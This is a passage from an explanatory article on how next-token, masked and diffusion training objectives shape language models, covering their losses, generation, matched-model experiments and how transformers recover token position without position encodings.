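# How Next-Token, Masked and Diffusion Training Shape the Internal Mechanisms of Language Models

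## What does each objective train a model to predict, and from what context?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns probabilities for tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. During training, the network predicts tokens that are hidden from it, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to give the correct tokens more probability. The three main training objectives hide different tokens. GPT-style, or autoregressive, models predict each token from the tokens to its left. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, fills in a few tokens missing from anywhere in a passage. Diffusion language models fill in any number of missing tokens, up to the entire text, so they can write from scratch without going left to right.

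All of these models use much the same architecture, the transformer, so researchers can look for the same internal parts in a GPT-style model and a diffusion model of similar size.

### The transformer, as far as it matters here

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at a position is its residual stream, and a layer only ever adds to it. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe what a layer does at each position as a plain sum:

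$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + a + m$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *a* is what the layer's attention adds to it, and *m* is what its MLP (a small feed-forward network) adds. Since the contributions add up, a researcher can delete or swap one and see how this affects the prediction.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* sets how much attention *i* pays to *j*. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, give the standard formula:

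$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes the scores positive and sum to 1 over all *j*. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

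GPT-style models restrict attention with a causal mask, which lets position *i* attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so *A* is zero whenever *j* is greater than *i*. BERT and diffusion models usually have no such mask, so their attention is bidirectional. The architectures can differ in little else. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave their smaller model the same size as OpenAI's first GPT and described the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking.

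### Three losses

A next-token model with weights θ minimises the following sum over a text of *n* tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. The correct token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, about 0.69 at probability one half, and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Multiplying the probabilities in the sum gives the model's probability for the whole text, so a lower loss means that the model assigns real text a higher probability. The causal mask makes the loss efficient to compute, because one pass through the network gives a prediction at every position, and no prediction can use the token being predicted.

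Without the mask, the method fails, even if the direct view of the target is blocked. Devlin and colleagues pointed out that a word in a bidirectional network with several layers could still "see itself" indirectly. For example, position 3 can pick up token 4 in the first layer, and the position that has to predict token 4 can then read it from position 3 in the second layer.

BERT's solution is to take the answer out of the input. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the positions at random and computed the loss on those alone. In the notation of *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025), with *M* for the set of chosen positions,

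$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\right]$$

where the condition on the right stands for all the tokens outside *M*, on both sides, and the expectation runs over texts and random choices of *M*.

The formula doesn't show what BERT puts in the chosen positions. It puts a special mask token in 80% of them, puts a random token in 10%, and keeps the original word in 10%. Devlin and colleagues did this because the mask token doesn't appear when users later fine-tune BERT on a practical task. As a result, about 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's training input are random replacements, so any visible word could be wrong. BERT was trained at the same time to judge whether two passages followed each other in the original document, a task with no counterpart in the other two objectives.

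Masked diffusion replaces the fixed 15% with a rate that changes from one training example to the next. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA in this way. For each training text they drew a number *t* uniformly between 0 and 1, masked each token independently with probability *t*, and computed

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = -\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{mask}]\, \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

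*x* is the original text and *x_t* is the partly masked copy. The indicator in front of the logarithm is 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so visible tokens contribute nothing to the loss. The word "diffusion" comes from image generation, where a network learns to undo noise that a fixed process has added step by step. For text, the noise is masking, and at *t* = 1 every token is masked.

### The diffusion loss as an average of masked losses

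Hold *t* at 0.15 and the sum inside the diffusion loss is BERT's loss, leaving aside the random and unchanged tokens. Write L_MLM(*t*) for the masked loss at rate *t*, and the whole expression becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(t)\, dt$$

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reached this form through a longer derivation from the general theory of diffusion models. They describe the result as a weighted average of masked language modelling losses.

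The weight 1/*t* corrects for the number of masked tokens rather than favouring lightly masked text. At rate *t*, about *tn* of the *n* tokens are masked, so the unweighted sum has six times as many terms at *t* = 0.9 as at *t* = 0.15. Dividing by *t* cancels this difference, leaving the average loss per masked token, multiplied by *n* and averaged evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

A second version has the same expected value but avoids the integral by drawing the number of masked tokens *k* uniformly from 1 to *n*, masking exactly *k* tokens, and weighting the sum by *n*/*k*. Nie and colleagues prefer this version for measuring a model's loss because its estimate stabilized after 128 random samples, while the first version needed more than 1,000.

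With the weighting, the loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which a next-token model minimises directly. Nie and colleagues emphasise this, since BERT's fixed masking rate gives no such bound and hence no proper model of whole texts. In practice the weight seems to matter less than the theory suggests. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares 1-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens with and without it. The unweighted model performed comparably throughout training and converged faster, though the weighted one was ahead on both benchmarks at the end. Both models trained on the full range of masking rates, which is what distinguishes LLaDA from BERT.

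### A six-word example

If each word in "Paris is the capital of France" is one token, a next-token model learns to predict "is" from "Paris", "the" from "Paris is", and so on up to "France" from "Paris is the capital of". Each position has exactly one context, so the sentence gives six predictions, counting "Paris" from an empty context.

When training uses every masking rate, the model may have to predict the word at any position from any subset of the other five. Each of the six positions has 2⁵ = 32 such subsets, so the sentence yields 6 × 32 = 192 conditional probabilities. Examples include "capital" given "Paris is the … of France", "Paris" given only "France", and "of" given no visible words. The six left-to-right predictions are also included, except that the mask tokens on the right also show how many words remain.

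BERT's masking can also produce all 192, but most of them occur very rarely. The table groups the contexts for one missing word, such as "capital", by how many of the other five words are also missing. The percentages follow from the two masking rules, assuming BERT's rule hides each word independently with probability 0.15.

| Other words missing | Number of contexts | Share of training at a fixed 15% | Share of training over all rates, weighted by 1/*t* |
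|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 44% | 17% |
| 1 | 5 | 39% | 17% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | 17% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.4% | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01% | 17% |

BERT nearly always predicts masked tokens from an almost complete sentence. A diffusion model trains as much on almost empty sentences as on almost complete ones, and without that training it couldn't start generating from a fully masked sequence. It spends little of its training on left-to-right contexts, the only kind a next-token model trains on. In the example sentence, the six left-to-right contexts carry about 7% of the total weight, and this share shrinks quickly as texts get longer.

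The objectives differ more at some positions than at others. In "Paris is the capital of France", a next-token model predicts "France" from the rest of the sentence, which is also BERT's most common context for that word. But the next-token model predicts "capital" from only "Paris is the", while a masked model usually has "of France" too. Many tests of factual recall put the answer at the end of the prompt, so they compare the models where their tasks are most alike.

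A masked diffusion model doesn't need *t*, which indicates how noisy the text is, as an input. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved that the correct prediction depends only on which tokens are visible, and showed that the loss is equivalent to training on every possible order of prediction. LLaDA accordingly has no input for *t*, and its architecture is close to that of an ordinary LLaMA without the causal mask.

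### How a diffusion model writes

A next-token model generates text by sampling one token, appending it to the text so far and running again. BERT was not designed to generate text. A diffusion model such as LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens, which it fills in over several passes called denoising steps. The user sets the number of mask tokens in advance.

In each step, the model predicts every masked position at once, keeps some of the predictions and re-masks the rest. Kept tokens stay fixed and become part of the context for the next step. A step that lowers the masking rate from *t* to *s* re-masks a fraction *s*/*t* of the predictions. With eight masks and four steps, the first step lowers the rate from 1 to 0.75 and keeps two of the eight predictions. The second lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5, re-masks two thirds of the remaining six and keeps the other two. After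 four steps, no masks remain.

In theory, the choice of which predictions to keep should be random, but Nie and colleagues found it more effective to keep those in which the model has the most confidence, and this has become common practice. Confidence usually means the probability of the top candidate at a position. In an easy example from a blog post, Devoto gave LLaDA "The quick brown fox jumps" followed by eight masks. A single pass predicted "over the lazy dog" and a full stop in the first five positions, and two blanks and a stray "jumps" in the remaining three. Confidence-based unmasking would keep the most confident of these predictions and leave the other positions for later passes, when the model has more context.

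Filling several positions in one step can produce words that don't fit together. Suppose that both names are missing from "… is the capital of …", and that the model splits its probability evenly between Paris and Rome in the first gap and between France and Italy in the second. If it draws both words in the same step, it draws them independently, and half of the resulting sentences are false. Researchers call this the factorisation error, and *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026) treats it as a well-known drawback of sampling in few steps. If the model instead fills one gap and runs again, the second word can follow from the first.

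In practice, the order of filling is also sometimes restricted. With the instruction-following version of LLaDA, Nie and colleagues could divide the answer into blocks, complete the blocks from left to right, and fill positions in any order only within a block. Rulli and colleagues ran LLaDA this way, whereas Dream, the other diffusion model in many of the later experiments, could fill any position at any time.

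### The models

Most of the evidence on internal mechanisms comes from a handful of models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Objective | Attention | Starting weights | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | next token | causal | random | 355M (medium version) |
| LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 | next token | causal | random | 7B, 8B |
| Qwen2.5 | next token | causal | random | 7B |
| BERT | masked, 15% | bidirectional | random | 110M, 340M |
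| LLaDA | masked diffusion | bidirectional | random | 8B |
| Dream | masked diffusion | bidirectional | Qwen2.5 | 7B |
| DiffuLLaMA | masked diffusion | bidirectional | LLaMA-2 | 7B |

OpenAI made GPT-2, Meta made the LLaMA models, and Alibaba made Qwen2.5. LLaDA comes from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Training for DiffuGPT, a smaller model related to DiffuLLaMA, started from GPT-2.

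Researchers often compare LLaDA with LLaMA-3 because the two match in size and both have 32 layers. But LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion, from different collections of text. Nie and colleagues also had to change the attention layers. A next-token model can store and reuse the keys and values of earlier tokens, and LLaMA-3 has only 8 key-value heads, which reduces the amount it stores. LLaDA can't reuse keys and values this way, because each newly filled word may alter the vectors at every other position, so it has the full 32 heads. Dream is more closely matched to Qwen2.5, but it started from Qwen2.5's weights and so inherited what that model had learned. In nearly all of these pairs, the objective changes along with the attention mask, the data or the starting weights.

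Dream also inherited a one-position shift from next-token models. At each position, a next-token model predicts the following token, so it predicts "France" at the position of "of". LLaDA predicts a masked token at the masked position itself. Dream's developers kept the shift to reuse the next-token model's weights, so anyone studying Dream's internals will find its predictions one position to the left of LLaDA's.

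As of 2026, diffusion language models are commercial products, though small ones beside the leading autoregressive systems, and their selling point is speed. Inception launched Mercury 2 on 24 February 2026. In *Introducing Mercury 2* (Inception, 2026), its chief executive, Ermon, claims that the model generates 1,009 tokens per second and matches the quality of other models built for speed. Its weights are closed, so users can reach it only through a proprietary programming interface. Google released DiffusionGemma, an open-weight conversion of its Gemma 4 model, on 10 June. It writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) acknowledge in *DiffusionGemma* that its output is worse than that of standard Gemma 4.

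DiffusionGemma, however, uses random words as noise instead of masks, and it can replace a word that it has already written, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. It is therefore not a masked diffusion model, and findings about LLaDA may not hold for it. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled masked diffusion up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*, well beyond the first version of LLaDA.

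### Tools for looking inside

A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a property such as a token's position or a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it.

**Ablation** tests whether the model uses a component. The researcher removes the output of a head, an MLP or a whole layer, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model performs.

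**Causal tracing** disrupts a model's computation, then restores parts of it to find which internal states matter for an answer. In Park and Jo's version, the model first processes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researcher stores every internal state. A second run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "Paris", which usually stops the model from predicting "France". Further runs add the same noise but restore one stored state at a time, or the attention or MLP output of a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "France" recovers, the restored state carried information needed for the answer. For diffusion models, Park and Jo appended mask tokens to the prompt and read the answer at the first one.

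The **logit lens** applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. This shows which tokens score highest at that layer, and repeating it at every layer shows roughly where in the network the model arrives at an answer. Early layers may store information in a form that the output matrix can't decode, so nonsense from the lens doesn't prove that a layer contains no relevant information.

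A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Many entries respond to one recognisable thing, such as French place names or closing brackets, so they are easier to interpret than the raw numbers in the vector.

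## How can one tell whether the objective caused a difference?

If LLaMA-3 has an attention pattern that LLaDA lacks, the cause may be the diffusion objective, but it may also be LLaDA's bidirectional attention, different training text or extra key-value heads. The difference may also be due to chance, since networks that start from different random weights don't end up the same. The table shows which of these factors differ in the three kinds of comparison that researchers usually make.

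| Factor | Off-the-shelf pair (LLaDA, LLaMA-3) | Converted pair (Dream, Qwen2.5) | Small matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | differs | differs | differs |
| Attention mask | differs | differs | usually differs |
| Training text | differs | Dream had extra text | same |
| Size | about the same | same | same |
| Starting weights | random, separate | Dream started from Qwen2.5 | random |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | about half, against all | about half, against all | masked share, against all |

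GPT-2 and BERT are an off-the-shelf pair too. The medium GPT-2 and the larger BERT are close in size, but they were trained on different text, and BERT also had its second training task. As the last row shows, a next-token model learns from every token it reads, a diffusion model from about half on average, and BERT from 15%, so equal amounts of text don't provide equal amounts of training.

The best way to find causes is to train models from scratch on the same text, changing the objective and the mask one at a time. If both change together, researchers can attribute a difference to the combination but not to either change alone. Converted pairs provide even weaker evidence, and off-the-shelf pairs provide the weakest. For example, Dream was converted from Qwen2.5, so any difference between them must have arisen during Dream's extra training, but the new text could have caused it as easily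 as the new objective. A researcher could check this by training a copy of Qwen2.5 on the same new text with next-token prediction.

A feature that LLaDA and LLaMA-3 share despite the differences in the table probably doesn't depend much on any of them. But Dream may have inherited the features it shares with Qwen2.5.

The best-designed studies have mostly used small models and measured only performance. Researchers have studied induction heads (attention heads that copy from earlier in the text) in small matched models, and circuits in pairs where one model was converted from the other. But much of the other work on internals compares off-the-shelf models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

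### Changing the objective and the mask separately

A model can be trained on masked prediction without bidirectional attention. A causal mask would normally stop the model from using the words to the right of a missing word to predict it, so Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, moved the masked tokens to the end of the text and kept their original position labels. If "capital" is missing from "Paris is the capital of France", the model receives "Paris is the of France" and then a mask labelled as position 4. Because the mask comes last, it can attend to all five visible words. The visible words still can't attend to later ones, so the model's representation of "the" doesn't use "France".

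They trained 24 models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the same collection. After that they fine-tuned the models on six language-understanding tasks. These are the average accuracies at 355 million parameters, using whichever attention mask worked better in fine-tuning:

| Objective | Causal attention | Bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 85.8 | 86.2 (opening part of the text only) |
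| Masked, 15% | 85.2 | 88.0 |

Changing only the objective lowered the score by 0.6 points, and changing only the attention raised it by 0.4. Changing both raised it by 2.2, so we cannot divide that gain between the objective and the attention. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that a model must be trained to predict from context on both sides before it can use bidirectional attention well. I would not rely on the exact numbers, though.

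At 125 million parameters the pattern is much weaker: changing the attention alone makes a difference of 0.6 points, and changing both the attention and the objective makes a difference of 0.8. Models that combine the masked objective with causal attention exist only at these two sizes.

Switching the mask in a finished model doesn't isolate the mask's effect either, because the model has adapted to the mask it trained with and the switch itself hurts performance. When Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter next-token model with bidirectional attention, its score fell from 85.8 to 77.1. The BERT-style model's score fell from 88.0 to 81.0 when they gave it a causal mask.

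*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the separation to diffusion. It uses the equivalence between the diffusion loss and training on every possible order of prediction. Its model, AO-GPT, receives the tokens of a text in shuffled order, each labeled with its original position, and predicts the next token in that order. The model keeps the causal mask, which now follows the shuffled order. Because the next token could belong anywhere in the text, the model also needs the position it has to fill as input.

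With the same architecture, at the size of the smallest GPT-2, the shuffled model learned more slowly than a left-to-right one. This could be partly because it had to learn so many orders at once, so Xue and colleagues also trained a model on a single fixed random order, and it too learned much more slowly than the left-to-right model. Left-to-right order is therefore easier to learn, but a perfect model would reach the same loss in any order, because the probabilities of the successive tokens always multiply to the probability of the whole text.

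They then kept the diffusion objective and compared attention masks, using AO-GPT and two diffusion models with bidirectional attention, SEDD and RADD. At about 350 million parameters, AO-GPT had a perplexity of 32.4 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 30.0 for SEDD and 28.5 for RADD. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Xue and colleagues attribute AO-GPT's higher perplexity to the order of the context. A bidirectional model makes the same prediction for a given set of visible words, whereas AO-GPT's prediction can change with the order in which it receives them. For the six-word sentence about Paris, this means there are 192 conditional probabilities for a bidirectional model and 1,956 for AO-GPT.

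To test the explanation, AO-GPT's predictions were averaged over 64 orderings of the same context. Its perplexity fell to 29.0, level with the bidirectional models. On LAMBADA, a collection of story passages, averaging lowered it from 49.8 to 44.3, still above SEDD's 42.8. The explanation seems largely right, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a tenth of AO-GPT's training used left-to-right order.

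None of these experiments measured what happens inside the models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did so in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for autoregressive models and for diffusion models with block-causal attention, in which a token can attend to its whole block and to earlier blocks but not to later ones. They trained both types with and without a concept module, a layer that expresses part of each prediction as a sum of labelled concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. In both types, models trained with more computing power predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of the prediction through them.

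The largest model, Steerling-8B, shows that diffusion training can work at 8 billion parameters without full bidirectional attention. But training pushed these models towards the labelled concepts, so the measurements are weak evidence about the mechanisms an ordinary model develops.

### Matched GPT-style and BERT-style models

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ettin suite, which pairs GPT-style and BERT-style models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and train on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in objective and attention mask, but because both change together, comparing the pair can't separate their effects.

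The BERT-style models were better at classification and the GPT-style models at generation. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, a BERT-style model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while a GPT-style model with 400 million scored 88.2. Weller and colleagues measured performance and pronoun choice, not internal mechanisms. But they released more than 200 checkpoints from training, and others could use them to find out when a given circuit forms under each objective.

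Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, showing each the same samples in the same order. Again the objective and the mask changed together, and again the tests covered only performance. At 610 million parameters, with 40% masking for the masked model, the average scores were:

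| Task | Next-token training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 83.6 | 87.0 |
| Recognising names | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Question answering | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| Document retrieval | 76.2 | 79.6 |

Some of the 20-point difference in question answering may come from a change in attention mask rather than from the objective. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention, so only the next-token models had to switch attention masks. The same switch lowered performance considerably in the experiments of Artetxe and colleagues.

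Which objective is better for classification also depends on when training stops. After 5,000 steps, the next-token model led 78.6 to 72.5, but by step 40,000 it trailed 83.5 to 86.4.

Chance may matter more than the published error margins suggest. The 1-billion-parameter masked models averaged 68.4, 62.0, 70.3 and 69.6 in question answering at masking rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, respectively. There is no obvious reason for the 30% model to do so much worse than those on either side. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning five times but trained only one model from scratch at each rate, so an unlucky training run could explain the low score at 30%. Similarly, an attention head that appears in one model but not in its partner could be an accident of one training run.

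The two projects got different results when they converted next-token models to masked training, so the result from one converted model can't be assumed to hold for others. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a next-token model and a masked model the same extra masked training, and the converted model did better at classification and about as well at question answering and retrieval. In the Ettin suite, converted GPT-style models did worse than models that had used masking from the start. The extra training was about 50 billion tokens in both projects, but it followed 100 billion tokens in the first and about 2 trillion in Ettin, so it made up a third of all training in the first and under 3% in Ettin. Weller and colleagues suspect that the shorter first phase favoured next-token training, which gets a signal from every token.

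### Why the perplexities don't compare

An autoregressive model's perplexity is exact. A diffusion model's usually comes from its training loss, which is only an upper bound. If σ stands for an order of filling in the text, then

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\sigma\, p_\theta(x \mid \sigma) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[-\log p_\theta(x \mid \sigma)\right]$$

The left side is the true loss of a model that picks its order at random, and the right side is the diffusion loss. They are equal only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order.

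Suppose a diffusion model gives a two-word text a probability of 0.04 from left to right and 0.01 from right to left. The average probability is 0.025, for a perplexity of 6.3. Averaging the logarithms instead gives 7.1, which is an upper bound on the perplexity. A next-token model with a perplexity of 6.7 would appear to beat the diffusion model when it is actually worse. The comparison is reliable only when the diffusion model's bound is lower than the next-token model's exact perplexity, in which case the diffusion model fits the text better.

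Perplexity can depend heavily on the order in which tokens are predicted. On the One Billion Words benchmark, the larger AO-GPT of Xue and colleagues had a perplexity of 50.2 from left to right and 65.9 averaged over random orders, with the same weights. Scoring both types of model from left to right makes the figures comparable, but a bidirectional model then needs a separate pass for every token, and the diffusion model is tested on an order that was rare in its training. Researchers studying mechanisms therefore can't choose two equally good models by matching their published perplexities. It is better to match the models on accuracy at the task under study.

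### Where to read the answer

Suppose the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and a researcher wants to know at which layer "France" appears. In a next-token model, or in Dream with its one-position shift, the researcher would look at the last prompt token, "of". In LLaDA, they would look at the mask token after "of". Weller and colleagues used the same shift as Dream when they converted their GPT-style models to masked prediction.

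Applying the logit lens at "of" in every model would be a mistake. LLaDA's loss ignores visible tokens, so training doesn't push the vector at "of" to resemble any particular word in the output vocabulary. The lens could return nonsense there even if the answer forms normally one position to the right.

Reading each model's activations at the position where it makes its prediction is fairer, but the positions still aren't equivalent. The residual stream at "of" starts from the vector for a real word, while the one at the mask starts from a vector that is the same for every missing word. Differences in the first few layers may reflect only these different starting vectors. The researcher must also choose how many masks to append, and a single mask at the end gives LLaDA the information that the answer is one token long.

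Behavioural tests have a similar problem. Weller and colleagues found that their BERT-style models chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than their GPT-style models, and attributed this to the masked objective. But the BERT-style models filled in a masked pronoun, while the GPT-style models ranked complete sentences by perplexity. The two groups therefore differed in test and attention mask as well as in objective.

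## How does each kind of model know where a token stands?

Attention ignores word order unless something else in the model supplies it. The score between two positions depends only on their query and key vectors, and a head then adds up the values, which gives the same total in any order. If a bidirectional transformer *f* has no position signals, then for any reordering π of its *n* input tokens,

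$$f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)_{\pi(i)}$$

Reordering the input reorders the output vectors in the same way without changing their values, so the vector for "dog" is the same in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Adding layers doesn't help, because the MLPs and the output matrix work on each position separately.

A model that fills in masks can't work like this. In "… is the capital of …", both gaps start from the same mask vector, so they have the same query, compare it with the same keys and collect the same values. The model therefore gives "Paris" the same probability in both gaps. If the answer is a row of fifty masks, all fifty get the same prediction.

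### Position from the causal mask

A causal mask breaks this symmetry, because each position attends to a different number of tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is enough to recover exact positions. The construction starts with a head whose keys are all identical, so it spreads its attention evenly. Its value is 1 at the start token (a marker that opens the text) and 0 everywhere else. At position *t* the head averages one 1 and *t* − 1 zeros, so it outputs 1/*t*. With bidirectional attention over eight tokens, the same head averages all eight values at every position, so its output doesn't vary with position.

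| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Bidirectional, eight tokens | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The bidirectional head measures the length of the text but not the position of any token in it. (If its value were 1 at mask tokens instead, it would measure the share of the text still masked, which would give a diffusion model an estimate of *t*.)

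The MLP in the same layer can turn 1/*t* into *t*, and later layers can use *t* to compute distances. Suppose two entries of the query at position *t* are (1, −*t*) and the matching entries of the key at position *i* are (*i*, 1). Their dot product is *i* − *t*, so the attention score drops by one for every token of distance. A single causal layer couldn't do this, because each position attends to the tokens before it as an unordered set. From the second layer on, the representations of those tokens can include their positions.

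The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The difference in the head's output between neighboring positions also shrinks quickly as the sequence goes on. It is 0.05 between positions 4 and 5, but about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

### Training without position encodings

Models normally get a position encoding, an explicit signal of where each token is. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with and without one on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The next-token models had 1.3 billion parameters and read 1,024 tokens at a time, and the masked models followed RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and read 128. The perplexities were:

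| Position encoding | Next token, causal | Masked, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vector for each position | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed sine and cosine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi, a penalty that grows with distance | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The two columns measure different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column. The causal model was always worse without the encoding than with learned vectors, but only slightly. The gap was larger on Wikipedia text, at 20.97 without the encoding against 20.42 with learned vectors, but still within the range that different random starting weights can produce in a similar setup. The masked model, by contrast, failed completely without the encoding.

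The columns differ in both objective and attention mask, but the symmetry argument shows that the mask is the cause. The argument doesn't depend on the loss, so any bidirectional model without position signals must fail in this way, including a diffusion model. A causal mask isn't always enough to locate a token, though. AO-GPT reads tokens in shuffled order, so its mask can indicate how many tokens the model has received, but not where they belong in the text.

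Haviv and colleagues tested whether the causal model without encodings had recovered positions by training probes to predict each token's position out of 1,024. The probes did no better than chance at the input, but could recover positions within four layers. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors. The probes were less accurate for later tokens, as expected from a signal like 1/*t*. Shuffling the words before a target token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relies on word order, but not that it uses absolute positions, because shuffling would also raise the loss of a model with explicit encodings.

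Kazemnejad and colleagues tested causal models on texts longer than those seen in training. They trained models with 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. On most tasks, training problems had lengths up to 20 and test problems up to 40. Models without position encodings ranked best overall, ahead of four explicit schemes. Their attention patterns most resembled those of models with a learned bias for each distance, and least resembled those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. Training therefore seems to favour relative distance, although the proof also allows absolute position.

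Later work suggests that the causal mask is a weaker substitute for position encodings than this ranking implies. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their absolute encodings only on early positions, so the encodings for later positions were untrained at test time. When training covered every position, models with absolute encodings did better than models without encodings, which did poorly on a task that requires copying from earlier in the text. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encodings matched a rotary model within its training window of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that window, it kept working at longer lengths than the rotary model but eventually failed as well.

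The causal mask also gives an uneven signal about position. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal models without position encodings could learn to favour the start of a sequence when the training data rewarded it, but not the end. Models with sine-wave or rotary encodings learned both, with or without a causal mask. If the causal mask worked as a full position encoding, the models without encodings should have learned to favour the end as easily as the start.

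### Where the signal is stored

Kazemnejad and colleagues showed one way to store position, but a trained model may use another. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found position information in an untrained causal transformer with random weights. They fed it random vectors instead of text, which could have given clues, and a probe could still estimate each position. The estimates improved with the number of layers.

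Their explanation is that averages vary less when they include more items. With random weights, attention is almost even, so the output at position *m* is roughly an average of *m* unrelated vectors. If the vectors have *d* entries and the weights have standard deviation σ, each entry of the attention output has variance

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

With *d* = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance is 0.094 at position 1, 0.024 at position 4 and 0.0002 at position 512. Under bidirectional attention over *L* tokens, the variance is *d*²σ⁴/*L* at every position. Chi and colleagues offer this as the reason BERT can't train without position encodings, although the symmetry argument is more general because it rules out every positional signal, not only variance.

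In a trained model, the lowest layer still followed the predicted curve, but the higher layers departed from it. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) argue in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that variance isn't enough and that similarity between neighbours is a better signal. Position 5 averages the same vectors as position 4 plus one more, while position 8 averages those same vectors plus four more. If attention is spread evenly and the value vectors are at right angles and equally long, the cosine similarity between position *m* and a later position *n* is √(*m*/*n*), which is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5 and 0.71 for positions 4 and 8.

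They measured how often the closer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance. They used small models with 10.6 million parameters, trained on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. Before the first attention layer, the score was near chance. After it, untrained models scored 97% to 99% and trained ones 80% to 95%. By the sixth layer of the trained models, the score was still 76% to 85%, while the equivalent score for variance ranged from 43% to 85%. Probes gave the same ranking in almost all layers.

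The two accounts are closely related because variance and similarity are both properties of the same running average. Training seems to preserve the average's direction better than its size. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither signal fully explains how their models reached perfect accuracy on tasks that depend on position. They also tested only short strings, so similarity may not remain the better signal in long texts. The formula gives a similarity of 0.999 at positions 400 and 401, which leaves little to distinguish them.

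### Learned position vectors in BERT and GPT-2

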